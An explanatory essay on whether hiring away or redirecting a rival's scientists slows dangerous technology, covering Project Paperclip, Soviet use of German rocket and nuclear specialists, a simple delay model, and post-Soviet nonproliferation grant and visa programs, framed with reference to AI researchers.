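# Recruiting or Redirecting a Rival's Scientists to Slow Dangerous Technology: The Historical Record and the Case of AI

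## How could hiring or redirecting scientists slow a dangerous technology?

States that fear a rival's weapons program have mostly targeted its materials and equipment. Some have also targeted its people by hiring scientists away, paying them to do other work, or stopping them from travelling. Governments did this with German specialists after the Second World War and with Soviet weapons scientists after 1991. The idea has now come up again for artificial intelligence (AI). Many leading AI researchers are Chinese, and China restricts their travel.

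On May 3, 1945, an American officer named Boris Pash picked up the physicist Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime nuclear research. According to an account reprinted in Isegoria's *The development of nuclear energy in Germany never got beyond the laboratory stage* (2025), General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, thought Heisenberg was "worth more to us than ten divisions of Germans" at that moment. Part of that worth came from keeping Heisenberg away from the Soviet Union, which Groves believed would have found him invaluable.

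Officials soon had names for the two motives. A 1946 telegram in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File* refers to an "exploitation and denial program" for German scientists. *Exploitation* means using a recruited scientist's skills to advance the recruiter's own program. *Denial* means keeping a scientist's skills from a rival, whether or not the recruiter uses them. Denial does not require a job offer. The same telegram contained instructions for the American commander in Europe to keep the scientists on the denial lists under the closest surveillance he could manage.

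*Redirection* means paying scientists to move from dangerous work to harmless work, usually in their own country. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, describes the best-known case. Since 1994 the United States had appropriated $227 million for two science centers, in Russia and Ukraine, that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The worry was less about Russia than about third countries and terrorist groups that might buy the expertise. Redirection could in principle also draw people out of a rival's active program, but only if the rival tolerated the arrangement.

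*Exit control* is a rule or practice by which a state stops its own citizens from travelling or emigrating. A government that prevents its weapons designers from leaving thwarts a foreign recruiter who wants to deny it their skills. It also keeps those designers away from a third country that would like to buy a bomb program, which helps *nonproliferation*, the effort to stop dangerous weapons or technologies from spreading to more states or groups.

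A rival can fall behind without the danger arriving any later. If a leading state hires researchers from a program that trails its own, its lead grows, but the date when someone anywhere in the world first has the dangerous capability stays the same, or comes sooner if the new staff speed up the leader's work. Hiring the same number from the leading program and giving them harmless work delays that date.

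### Why people matter: tacit knowledge

Hiring or redirecting a rival's scientists would do little to slow its work if the rival could get everything it needed from documents. The best-known argument that it cannot is in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Explicit knowledge is whatever people can write down, copy and send. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how, such as how to ride a bicycle, that people learn by practice and pass on in person, and that documents do not fully convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that, if designers stopped work for long enough and trained no successors, a later generation would in some sense have to reinvent the bomb.

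Part of their evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, which MacKenzie sets out at length in *Knowing Machines*. By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea and much of the physics. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plans made room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, so it is only a rough measure of missing know-how. Still, very able people who had the explicit knowledge greatly underestimated how much work remained.

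MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. Their interviewees said that a new designer with the right background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the trade properly. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the craft and had given up. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the whole country in the late 1980s, while another put the figure nearer seventy. Denying a rival this expertise looks feasible only because so few people have it. But MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and that members of a threatened profession have good reason to call their work an art.

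The attempts to copy a bomb are harder to dismiss as special pleading. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of an American design. Soviet scientists needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and was questioned about why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Tacit knowledge doesn't account for the full four years, though, because the Soviet Union also had to build an entire atomic industry during that time. Pakistan may be the clearer case. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* cites, with some caution, news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. This help seems to have done little to speed up the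 Pakistani program.

The foreign programs that reached a first nuclear test all seem to have succeeded at it, which counts against the view that the skill cannot spread without the people. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests despite having full access to Los Alamos's documents, but its staff had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures were partly due to ambition. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later programs start out knowing the task is possible, that civilian nuclear power teaches some of the relevant skills, and that simpler routes to a crude weapon may exist.

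Dennis's interpretation fits all this best. Dennis wrote in the CIA's journal in 2013 that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a determined program, but the program will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. Dennis called this a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

### Skills that sit in teams

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past biological weapons programs, chiefly the American and Soviet ones. She concluded that a state can gather the right information and experts and still fail, because how managers organize the work and whether colleagues can talk to one another matter as much. Scientists from related civilian fields also need time to learn weapons work. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes accomplished Soviet civilian scientists who needed about five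 years to acquire weapons-specific skills, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them.

Her later book on the same subject drew a set of reviews, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. One reviewer, Philip Egert, points to her evidence that both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites and teams. Another, Jacques Hymans, asks how the Soviet program accomplished anything if it was as badly run as she says. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that some directors and political patrons worked around the system, but that their successes did not spread to the rest of the program. Her answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any success can be explained by a good local boss.

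If skill sits largely in teams, a scientist hired alone brings less than their résumé suggests, and the colleagues who stay behind keep much of what the group knew. The recruiter therefore gains less than it hoped, as does a third country that hires one expert and has no team to put around them. Hiring the whole group, or the one person who held it together, may set the rival back far more than the number of people lost would suggest. Redirection has the opposite problem. Alex Spelling, who also reviewed the book, relays its warning that programs that re-employ whole clusters of former weapons researchers need close oversight, because they may be paying to keep a working weapons team intact.

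Rivals can also replace the people they lose. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. They educated their own scientists, sent some abroad for training, and brought them home. A state can also fill some gaps in its knowledge without a teacher. Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to a small handling error during assembly. They found the cause themselves, which Carrigan estimates probably took weeks.

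Tacit knowledge also becomes less scarce as a technology matures. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. Early on, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. So recruiting scientists is more likely to slow a technology before anyone has built their know-how into equipment.

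### How much time does a departure buy?

If losing people slows a program without stopping it, the quantity to estimate is the delay. The formula below uses assumed inputs to illustrate how the factors interact.

A program's *effective research labor* is the number of its researchers, weighted by how much each contributes. Suppose the program's speed is proportional to effective research labor raised to a power λ (lambda) from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, doubling the labor doubles the speed. At λ = 0.5, doubling the labor raises the speed by only about 41%, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment. At λ = 0, extra researchers make no difference, because something else, such as the supply of fissile material, limits the speed.

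Now let the program lose a share s of its effective research labor. Its speed falls to (1−s)^λ of what it was. Work that would have taken T more years therefore takes T × (1−s)^(−λ) years, and the difference is the delay:

delay = T × ((1−s)^(−λ) − 1)

If a rival needs three more years to develop the technology and loses 10% of its effective research labor, the delay at λ = 0.5 is 3 × (0.9^(−0.5) − 1) = 0.16 years, or about two months. At λ = 1, the delay is four months. If the rival replaces half of the lost labor, the net loss s falls to 5%, and the delay at λ = 0.5 shrinks to about four weeks.

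Those are small effects for such a large raid. But a recruiter could cause the same two-month delay with far fewer offers if a few people each contribute five times the average, because 2% of the staff would then account for 10% of the effective labor. The delay also grows faster than the loss. With the other assumptions unchanged, a 30% loss delays the rival by about seven months, more than three times as long as a 10% loss.

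The formula omits effects that could make the delay longer or shorter. It treats labor as a quantity that shrinks smoothly, but losing a whole team might do much more damage than the team's share of the workforce implies. It also assumes that the rival doesn't react. A government that notices its scientists leaving may raise their pay, spend more on the program or close the border, and a strong enough reaction could cancel a two-month delay or leave the program better funded than before.

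A real estimate needs evidence on three quantities. One is how irreplaceable the leavers are, which determines s and how quickly it shrinks. Studies of scientific fields that lost their leading figures offer relevant evidence. The estimate also depends on who counts as a leaver. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), writing for the research organization RAND about the former Soviet weapons complexes, argued that the danger of lost expertise extended beyond scientists to skilled technicians, retirees and key administrators. A recruiter who looked only for famous scientists would miss these people.

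The delay is also proportional to T, the time the program still has to run. At λ = 0.5, the same 10% loss delays a program with ten years to go by about six and a half months, and a program six months from finishing by about ten days. Governments are most likely to be paying attention when a rival is close to success, but by then a recruiter has little left to gain by denying the rival its scientists.

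Last, the formula ignores where departing scientists go. It gives the same delay whether a physicist takes up civilian research at home, joins the recruiter's own weapons laboratory, or sells the skill to a third country. That is correct for the rival's timetable, but the destination can change when the dangerous capability first appears anywhere. A physicist who joins a competing laboratory may bring that date forward, by an amount that depends on how much the recruiter needed the help. One who goes to a third country may give a bomb program to a state that had none, an outcome that redirection is largely meant to prevent.

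## Did taking German scientists after 1945 keep them from the Soviet Union?

Four victorious powers looked for German weapons specialists in 1945, and a specialist whom one of them missed could easily end up working for another. Historians now know a good deal about what the Soviet Union did with the specialists it got, which helps in judging what it lost by not getting the rest.

The most famous people the Soviet Union missed were the builders of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, their leader Wernher von Braun and about 1,000 other engineers and family members left eastern Germany for the American-held zone on June 20, 1945, just ahead of the Red Army. Soviet specialists who reached the Mittelwerk, the underground V-2 factory, found it mostly abandoned and key documents missing.

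### How Project Paperclip worked

The American program grew out of wartime intelligence work. Hagmann recounts in *Physicists as reparations?* (2023) that Allied units wrote more than 3,000 reports between 1944 and 1947 on German research and the important people in it. In July 1945 the United States used this intelligence to start a secret recruitment program, whose stated aim was to shorten the war against Japan. It was later named Paperclip, after the clips that held the candidates' dossiers. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), which answered to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew up target lists and ran the program.

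Officials did not at first intend the scientists to stay. Schroeder (2019), in *Programs of denial*, describes a plan for a short-term military operation in which specialists would remain in army custody while they worked. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, came under this plan. He signed a contract with the US Army Signal Corps in March 1947 and entered the United States without a valid visa. An officer reported regularly on his work and behavior, and investigators read his private letters.

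Early in 1946 Paperclip became a long-term immigration program. Schroeder attributes this partly to rising tension with the Soviet Union and partly to a shortage of family housing and money, which gave officers a reason to move specialists out of custody and into ordinary life. The State Department, which issued visas, had to apply laws against admitting fascists and was slow to cooperate. But in late 1946 it let the Joint Chiefs authorize visas, and in late 1947 it left the military and the Justice Department to decide who was a security risk. In May 1949 an officer escorted Ziegler into Canada at Niagara Falls so that he could re-enter the United States legally. Ziegler became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954.

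Keeping German scientists from the Soviet Union became the main American aim as relations between the two countries worsened. This didn't always require giving the scientists jobs in America. The US Army had moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, in the Soviet zone of Germany, to the town of Heidenheim in its own zone. Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, opposed employing German scientists in his own field. He wrote in November 1946 that foreign physicists should have no contact with the American atomic program, because the security of its information "would get out of control". His memorandum is attached to *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff paper for the government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

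By April 1948 the JIOA's director, Navy Captain Bosquet Wev, was warning the Pentagon that more delay over visas might let the Russians get the scientists. A top-secret American memorandum of April 1949 sorted Austrian scientists into categories to keep them from the Soviet Union. One list was of Austrian citizens whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs", since Vienna lay in the middle of the Soviet zone. Hagmann found that it included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, all of whom were already living outside Austria.

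Editha Karl-Kroupa's case shows how far the program had moved from its aim of using scientists' skills. A chemist who specialized in radioactive elements, she arrived in New York in June 1953 without a job. Most government laboratories had no interest in her or expected trouble over her security clearance. The JIOA wrote to more than 20 large companies before Monsanto hired her as an analytical chemist in January 1954. An agency that cared only about using her skills would have had little reason to bring her over before she had a job offer.

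Estimates of how many people came vary with the source and the period covered. Hagmann counts 642 specialists who entered under Paperclip and related programs between May 1945 and December 1952, a few of them neither German nor Austrian. The Advisory Committee's staff gave a figure of 1,600 or more through the early 1970s, including the scientists' dependents. Schroeder gives as many as 1,600 researchers and technicians, not counting their families. The historian Michael Neufeld, whom Hagmann cites, estimated about 900 specialists from Germany and Austria, and 6,000 to 7,000 from the whole world if the successor programs are included. The figure of 642 is the firmest, and it covers the years when keeping specialists from the Soviet Union could have mattered most.

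The recruits also varied in quality. In March 1951 the commandant of the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine wrote that the first Paperclip group had been of real value, but that those who arrived in 1949 were generally less competent and would need culling. Some of the people the recruiters wanted most turned them down, saying they had to rebuild research in Germany.

### Who got through the screening

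Government policy was to keep out "ardent Nazis", but party membership alone did not disqualify anyone. In 1948 Wev conceded that most German scientists had belonged to the Nazi Party or one of its affiliates, but he blamed circumstances that had affected every German. He endorsed the view that continuing to treat such ties as significant was "beating a dead Nazi horse".

Hubertus Strughold had directed the German air force's institute of aviation medicine during the war. American intelligence reported in April 1947 that his successful career under Hitler seemed to show that he fully agreed with Nazism, although colleagues described him as indifferent to politics or opposed to the Nazis. Wev gave him a security certificate in September 1948. When asked on a 1952 civil service form whether he had ever belonged to a fascist organization, Strughold answered, "Not in my opinion." Ziegler left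 Germany before a denazification court reached a verdict on him, and the court eventually dropped the case because he was absent.

The journalist Linda Hunt made a more serious charge in her book *Secret Agenda* (1991), that officials had unfavorable security reports rewritten so that visas would go through. The Advisory Committee's staff drew on Hunt's book, but the documents they attached on Strughold show only that the agency that wanted the scientists could also certify them, and that it certified him although investigators had doubted him.

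The rocket engineers had the worst wartime record. After British bombers hit their research center at Peenemünde, the Germans moved V-2 production into the Mittelwerk tunnels and used prisoners from Dora, an outlying camp of Buchenwald. Thousands died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. Mick, in *Serving Two Dictators*, reports that the leading rocket specialists regularly visited the tunnels and saw the prisoners' suffering. He adds that Walter Dornberger, who was responsible for the army's rocket program, and Arthur Rudolph, a leading member of the team, had explicitly asked for prisoners. The United States took in the team anyway. Watkins (2014), reviewing a history of the program in *Operation Paperclip*, notes that Kurt Debus, whom he calls an ardent Nazi, went on to run the launch center at Cape Canaveral. Whether a state can justify employing such people is a separate question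 from whether the policy worked, but Wev used the need to keep them from Moscow to argue against looking too closely at their pasts.

The JIOA, which existed in large part to keep expertise from Moscow, was also once led by a man who became a Soviet spy. In 1967 an American court sent William Henry Whalen, a former director of the agency, to prison for giving military secrets to the Soviet Union. Hagmann does not connect those secrets to the recruits.

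### The Soviet Union takes its share

At first, Soviet recruiters tried to win over German scientists with better offers. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer, sent people into the American zone to promise high pay, food rations and, above all, the chance to stay in Germany. Few of von Braun's colleagues accepted. Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight controls, did, and he soon had hundreds of Germans working for him on drawings and production. Mick thinks that in 1946 the rocket researchers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than those in America.

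In May 1946 Stalin secretly ordered all the missile work, and the Germans doing it, moved to the Soviet Union by the end of the year. Ivan Serov, the head of the Soviet secret police in Germany, code-named the operation Osoaviakhim and planned it as a surprise so that nobody could run away. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) describes how Gröttrup and his senior colleagues attended a meeting on October 21, stayed for a party afterwards, and learned at four in the morning that soldiers were already loading their neighbors onto trains. Each specialist received a notice promising a five-year contract.

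Siddiqi gives a figure of about 6,000 Germans from various industries and Smithsonian magazine as many as 7,000, while Mick writes of some 2,300 experts and their families. These figures roughly agree if Mick's excludes the relatives. Only 152 of the specialists worked in rocketry, or 495 people with their families. Mick estimates that around 3,000 experts in total went to the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1947, more than four times the number that Paperclip brought to the United States by the end of 1952. Most of the 3,000 were technicians without a university degree.

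The nuclear specialists had gone first. Oleynikov, in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), recounts how Soviet physicists dressed as secret police colonels followed the army into Berlin in May 1945. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, when the country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. They came back with Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had separated isotopes by diffusion before the war, and the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, who brought his laboratory with him. Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the company that made Germany's uranium, had moved to a village west of Berlin in the hope that British or American troops would get there first. Two of the disguised physicists found him in mid-May and invited him to Berlin for a few days of talks, but he didn't return home for ten years.

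### What the rocket specialists contributed

In the autumn of 1947, a Soviet-German team launched eleven V-2s from Kapustin Yar, a new test range in the southern steppe, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. At least one flew about 180 kilometers off course, and a history published by War on the Rocks concludes that the program still depended heavily on the German guidance specialists. *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*, a declassified US National Security Agency history, describes captured factories, weapons and scientists as the nucleus of the Soviet effort.

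Siddiqi gives the Germans a smaller role. When the Soviets asked Gröttrup's group in 1946 for ways to improve the V-2, the Germans submitted about 150 proposals. The Soviets accepted half and asked for more study of the rest. German ideas also seem to have gone into the early work on the R-2, a stretched V-2 with more than twice the range. But Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of long-range missiles, used the Germans as little as he could. He reportedly objected to the deportation because "we must have a little more self-respect". Chertok told Smithsonian magazine that Korolev also saw the Germans as competitors.

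Korolev's attitude influenced how the Soviets used Gröttrup's people. They were gradually concentrated on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where they designed a longer-range missile that reviewers praised but nobody built. The CIA's *Evaluation of German and Soviet Missile Research Program at KB No. 3* (1954) records a similar pattern at another design bureau, as described by a German engineer who had worked there. Germans and Soviets worked side by side until 1948, when the bureau put the Germans behind barred doors and high fences. The Germans drafted designs for Soviet engineers to adapt, but the Soviets withheld data the Germans needed, for security reasons. The engineer thought this put the bureau's chief in a dilemma, because his superiors wanted to hear that his staff could manage without Germans, but separating the two groups early cut short the training his staff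 needed to do so.

The Germans had their own reasons to hold back. Mick shows that many first hoped to earn their way home by working hard, but when they finished a project, the authorities gave them a bonus and another project. Some on Gorodomlya were already limiting their effort in 1947 and 1948. Over the following years, most did what their jobs required but stopped offering new ideas, since being useful seemed to lengthen their stay. Coercion helped the Soviet Union reproduce an existing weapon, but it was much less effective for developing the next one.

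Harrison's *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (2000) reports that Soviet engineers had an improved V-2 of their own, the R-1, by 1948 and the R-2 by 1949. Harrison notes that Soviet writers played down the German contribution, while some Western historians credited the West with nearly everything. Chertok held that the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957, had no German "birth marks", but the German historian Olaf Przybilski saw a resemblance to conical shapes that Gröttrup's team had proposed. Harrison's more useful point here is that the V-2 had shown that a big, long-range missile was possible and that others could repeat what Germany had done. Recruiting German scientists could not keep that knowledge from the Soviet Union.

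### What the nuclear specialists contributed

In January 1957 the CIA addressed the same question about the bomb in a secret assessment, now declassified, titled *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957). The CIA judged the German contribution "considerable" and traced it laboratory by laboratory. The clearest case was Riehl's group of about 12 scientists at Elektrostal, near Moscow, who were assigned to produce pure uranium metal. They could not get it pure enough from uranium oxide, but then succeeded with uranium tetrafluoride. By mid-1946 the plant was producing a ton a month. The CIA concluded that the Germans had probably sped up this program by 6 to 12 months in 1946.

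At Sukhumi on the Black Sea, the groups under Hertz and von Ardenne developed porous barriers for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion and an instrument for monitoring the enrichment. Other Germans worked on reactors at Obninsk and on heavy water near Moscow. The CIA doubted that any of them had contributed directly to weapons design or to the reactors that made plutonium. But by taking on other work, they freed Soviet scientists to concentrate on the bomb.

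The Soviets set up parallel groups on the same projects, one of Germans and Soviets together and one of Soviets only. They passed the Germans' results to the Soviet group and shared almost nothing in return. They began sending prisoners of war home in 1949. In the fall of 1952 they gathered most of the scientists at Sukhumi and took them off secret work. When the first group left for home in March 1955, their knowledge was about two and a half years old. Nearly all of the scientists were home by the end of that year. The CIA thought they could have kept contributing a good deal to the military program, and that the Soviet authorities sent them home because they did not trust them in it.

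All of this rests on what the returnees told British and American interviewers in 1954 and 1955. The interviews came out of an operation called DRAGON RETURN, which encouraged scientists to defect after they returned to East Germany (Burr 2018, *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*). The returnees could describe their own laboratories very well but had little way of knowing what the Soviets did with the results. Nobody interviewed the Soviet scientists working in parallel.

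Oleynikov, a Russian weapons physicist, compared the Germans' stories with declassified Soviet accounts. His findings support the CIA's assessment of the diffusion barriers, since the German designs let a plant's capacity rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5, provided its compressors could work at higher pressure. But the CIA overrated the work on heavy water, believing that a plant at Norilsk in the far north had advanced Soviet production considerably. According to Oleynikov, contaminated ammonia filled the plant with foam when it started up in 1952, it ran irregularly and at great expense, and the authorities ordered it shut in 1962.

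Oleynikov's overall estimate is much larger than the CIA's. He writes that German resources saved the Soviet program up to five years, but he counts materials and equipment as well as people. Soviet search teams had shipped home 300 tons of uranium compounds, enough to start the first research reactor and the first reactor for making plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, estimated that the uranium alone had saved a year. German electronics and instruments filled Soviet laboratories for years afterwards.

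The five-year estimate looks high. Kurchatov's estimate of a year and the CIA's of 6 to 12 months add up to two years at most, and they may overlap, because Riehl's group made its metal largely from the seized uranium. The enrichment work could not have brought forward the first Soviet test, in 1949, because that bomb used plutonium. Its design came from American plans that spies had obtained, and Oleynikov is firm that the Germans did not design it. He believes the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the Germans, probably within the ten years that American intelligence had estimated.

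### What denial achieved

The Western powers did keep some important people out of Soviet hands, including von Braun's team and the leading German nuclear physicists, whom Britain held at a country house called Farm Hall in 1945. The Soviet Union nonetheless tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and had an intercontinental missile in 1957, when a senior NATO official reportedly exclaimed that the West had captured the wrong Germans.

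For nuclear weapons he had a point. If Riehl had been in the British or American zone in May 1945, Soviet uranium metal would probably have come 6 to 12 months later, on the CIA's estimate. That is a large delay from the loss of about a dozen people, as one would expect when a few specialists can do something that nobody else in the program can. It is an upper limit for the delay to the bomb itself, because Soviet chemists might have found the method faster under pressure, or another step might have held the program up anyway. The case also suggests targeting people with production experience. Riehl was an industrial chemist whose team had made uranium metal by the ton, while the 1949 list named famous theorists and came four months before the first Soviet test, too late for denial to cause much delay.

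The case of the rocket engineers is harder to judge. Von Braun's group had more experience and cohesion than Gröttrup's, and Stalin took missiles seriously, so it might have helped the Soviet program substantially. But the Soviets took 152 rocket specialists, learned from them how to build and fire the V-2, and then excluded them from further work, largely because Korolev and his colleagues wanted to design their own missiles. It seems likely that they would have treated von Braun the same way, in which case denying him to Moscow delayed the Soviet program by months rather than years. Paperclip's larger effect was probably his team's contribution to American rocketry, which is exploitation. The program tried to give the Americans better long-range missiles than the Soviets, not to slow the development of such missiles in general.

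Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, did more for the spread of nuclear weapons after the Soviets let him go than while they held him. He had worked at Sukhumi under the physicist Max Steenbeck, helping to develop a small, light centrifuge for enriching uranium. The Soviets kept him in a transit camp in Kiev for two years and released him in 1956. At a conference the following year he realized that his group had been far ahead of Western work, and he filed for a patent. American scientists raised money to have him repeat the experiments at the University of Virginia, and in August 1960 West Germany classified its centrifuge research at Washington's request. Oleynikov traces European and Japanese enrichment plants, and the later programs of Pakistan and Iraq, to the work of Steenbeck and Zippe.

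## Did paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work stop them from selling their skills?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Western officials feared that its weapons scientists, whose own state could no longer pay them, would go to work for Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1991 that about 60,000 experts on weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet republics were at risk, and American officials were still using that figure to set targets in 2007, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

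The fear that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills had a basis. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which summarizes a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory. In interviews for *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli heard of salaries as low as $7 a month. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research center, killed himself. A policy memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the region, attributes his death to despair over employees who had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation".

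Most of the scientists who left did nothing dangerous. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe many leading scientists taking top posts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, while thousands of others gave up science altogether. The emigration hurt Russia without helping anyone build a bomb. The Western programs were aimed at the much smaller number of scientists who might sell their weapons skills, and nobody could measure that number.

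### The programs

The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. It was one of the largest of these programs and gave competitive grants for non-military research to teams that had to include at least some weapons researchers. By December 2007 it had funded 2,578 proposals with 69,218 participants at a cost of $785.2 million, according to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008). That is about $11,000 per participant over 13 years. A sister body, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, did the same work from Kyiv.

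The US Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, started its own program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), in 1994. IPP topped up the salaries of weapons scientists who did civilian work and hoped to eventually move them into private-sector jobs. To help with that move, after an early phase of direct contacts between laboratories, it required an American company to join each project and share the cost. By 2007 the department had spent about $309 million on IPP and reported that it had supported more than 16,770 people at about 200 institutes. Another department program tried to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities from 1998 until 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired.

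None of these programs aimed to slow Russia's own weapons work, and Russia was a partner in them. After GAO criticized IPP in 1999, Congress barred the program from paying people who had never done weapons work. Congress also barred it from paying anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them, but according to GAO's summary, that ban did not cover people still working on nuclear weapons.

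### How a grant worked

According to GAO's auditors, an American national laboratory drew up the proposal for an IPP grant. Its project leader listed everyone who would work on the project and classified each person as having direct experience with weapons of mass destruction, indirect experience with the underlying technologies, or neither. The Energy Department wanted at least 60% of a project's staff to have relevant experience from before 1991. A board of laboratory representatives reviewed the proposal and passed it to the department's headquarters, which consulted the State Department and other agencies before deciding.

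IPP had no tax exemption agreement with the Russian government, so the department then sent the money through one of three tax-exempt bodies: the ISTC, the Ukrainian center or an American foundation. To get paid, participants had to declare whether they had weapons experience and choose a code for it. The ISTC's list included separate codes for detonators, heavy-water production and the dissemination of biological agents. The institute's director and then its parent ministry certified each declaration.

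The scientists did the work, shipped the product to the American laboratory, and sent a technical report and an invoice. When the ISTC or the Ukrainian center handled the project, it paid them quarterly into their personal bank accounts, which presumably made it harder for a director short of cash to divert the money.

Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said that their payments had arrived between three months and a year late, a serious fault in a program meant to help people resist better offers. The background check also depended heavily on the scientists' own declarations. Russia refused to hand over résumés for the ISTC's projects, and three laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask about a person's past. ISTC staff told GAO that they couldn't verify anyone's weapons background and relied on what the institute told them.

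### Visas instead of grants

The United States also offered a few of these scientists immigrant visas. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* set aside up to 750 for people from the former Soviet republics with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields. It waived the usual requirement of a job offer, which marks it as a denial measure, like Paperclip's handling of Editha Karl-Kroupa. One of the act's Senate backers warned that scientists might be driven "to market their skills to unscrupulous nations".

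The Immigration and Naturalization Service's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1995) describes how hard it was to prove that someone belonged in the program. The agency had asked applicants for written testimony from two recognized experts in their field or from an American official. But secrecy rules kept some of the best-qualified people from documenting their work or asking colleagues to vouch for it. Meanwhile, the economic crisis had hurt far more people than the act covered, and the agency was receiving letters that credited unqualified applicants with weapons expertise. The 1995 rule asked for the applicant's official Soviet work-record book and let the agency consult the CIA and the Defense and State Departments.

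By then the act had a year to run. When it expired in October 1996, roughly 450 scientists had used it, less than 1% of the 60,000 thought to be at risk, and about 300 of the 750 visas were left over. In September 2002 Congress revived the act for four years and raised the limit to 950 visas. But the government did not publish the rule for the new round, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005), until April 2005, which left about 16 months for applications. Applicants now needed a letter from the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which had dealt with these scientists for years and was better placed to judge them.

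Even at this scale, visas can help keep weapons skills from other buyers if the right people come. The American lists of 1949 had named the scientists to recruit, but the 1992 act left it to scientists, or someone acting for them, to apply. The designers with the most to sell may also have had the most trouble proving their expertise.

### Who said they would go

Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out whether the grants had changed scientists' minds. They had a Russian polling firm interview 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the ISTC. The interviewers sought out more ISTC grantees and rejected applicants than a random sample would include, and Gerber and Ball weighted the answers to correct for this. Only 52 of the scientists they reached (7.4%) refused to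 take part.

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that about a fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state, with North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq given as examples. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had never applied for one or had applied and failed. Older scientists, women, and people in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as those who hadn't.

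The gap between 12% and 25% is the best-known evidence that redirection works, and Ball concluded that "the programs work". But the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who won Western money may also have had Western friends, decent English and a realistic hope of a job in Germany, and may have had little interest in Iran for those reasons. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the same data, reports that Russian grants made no difference to scientists' willingness to work in such countries. This partly answers the objection, because if Western grants had merely picked out able or energetic scientists, Russian grants should have done much the same. It doesn't rule out Western contacts as the explanation, since scientists could have had those before the grant and won it partly through them.

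Rejected applicants would have been a better comparison group, since they too had wanted Western money. They made up 12% of the sample, or about 70 people, but the published summary of the lecture groups them with scientists who had never applied.

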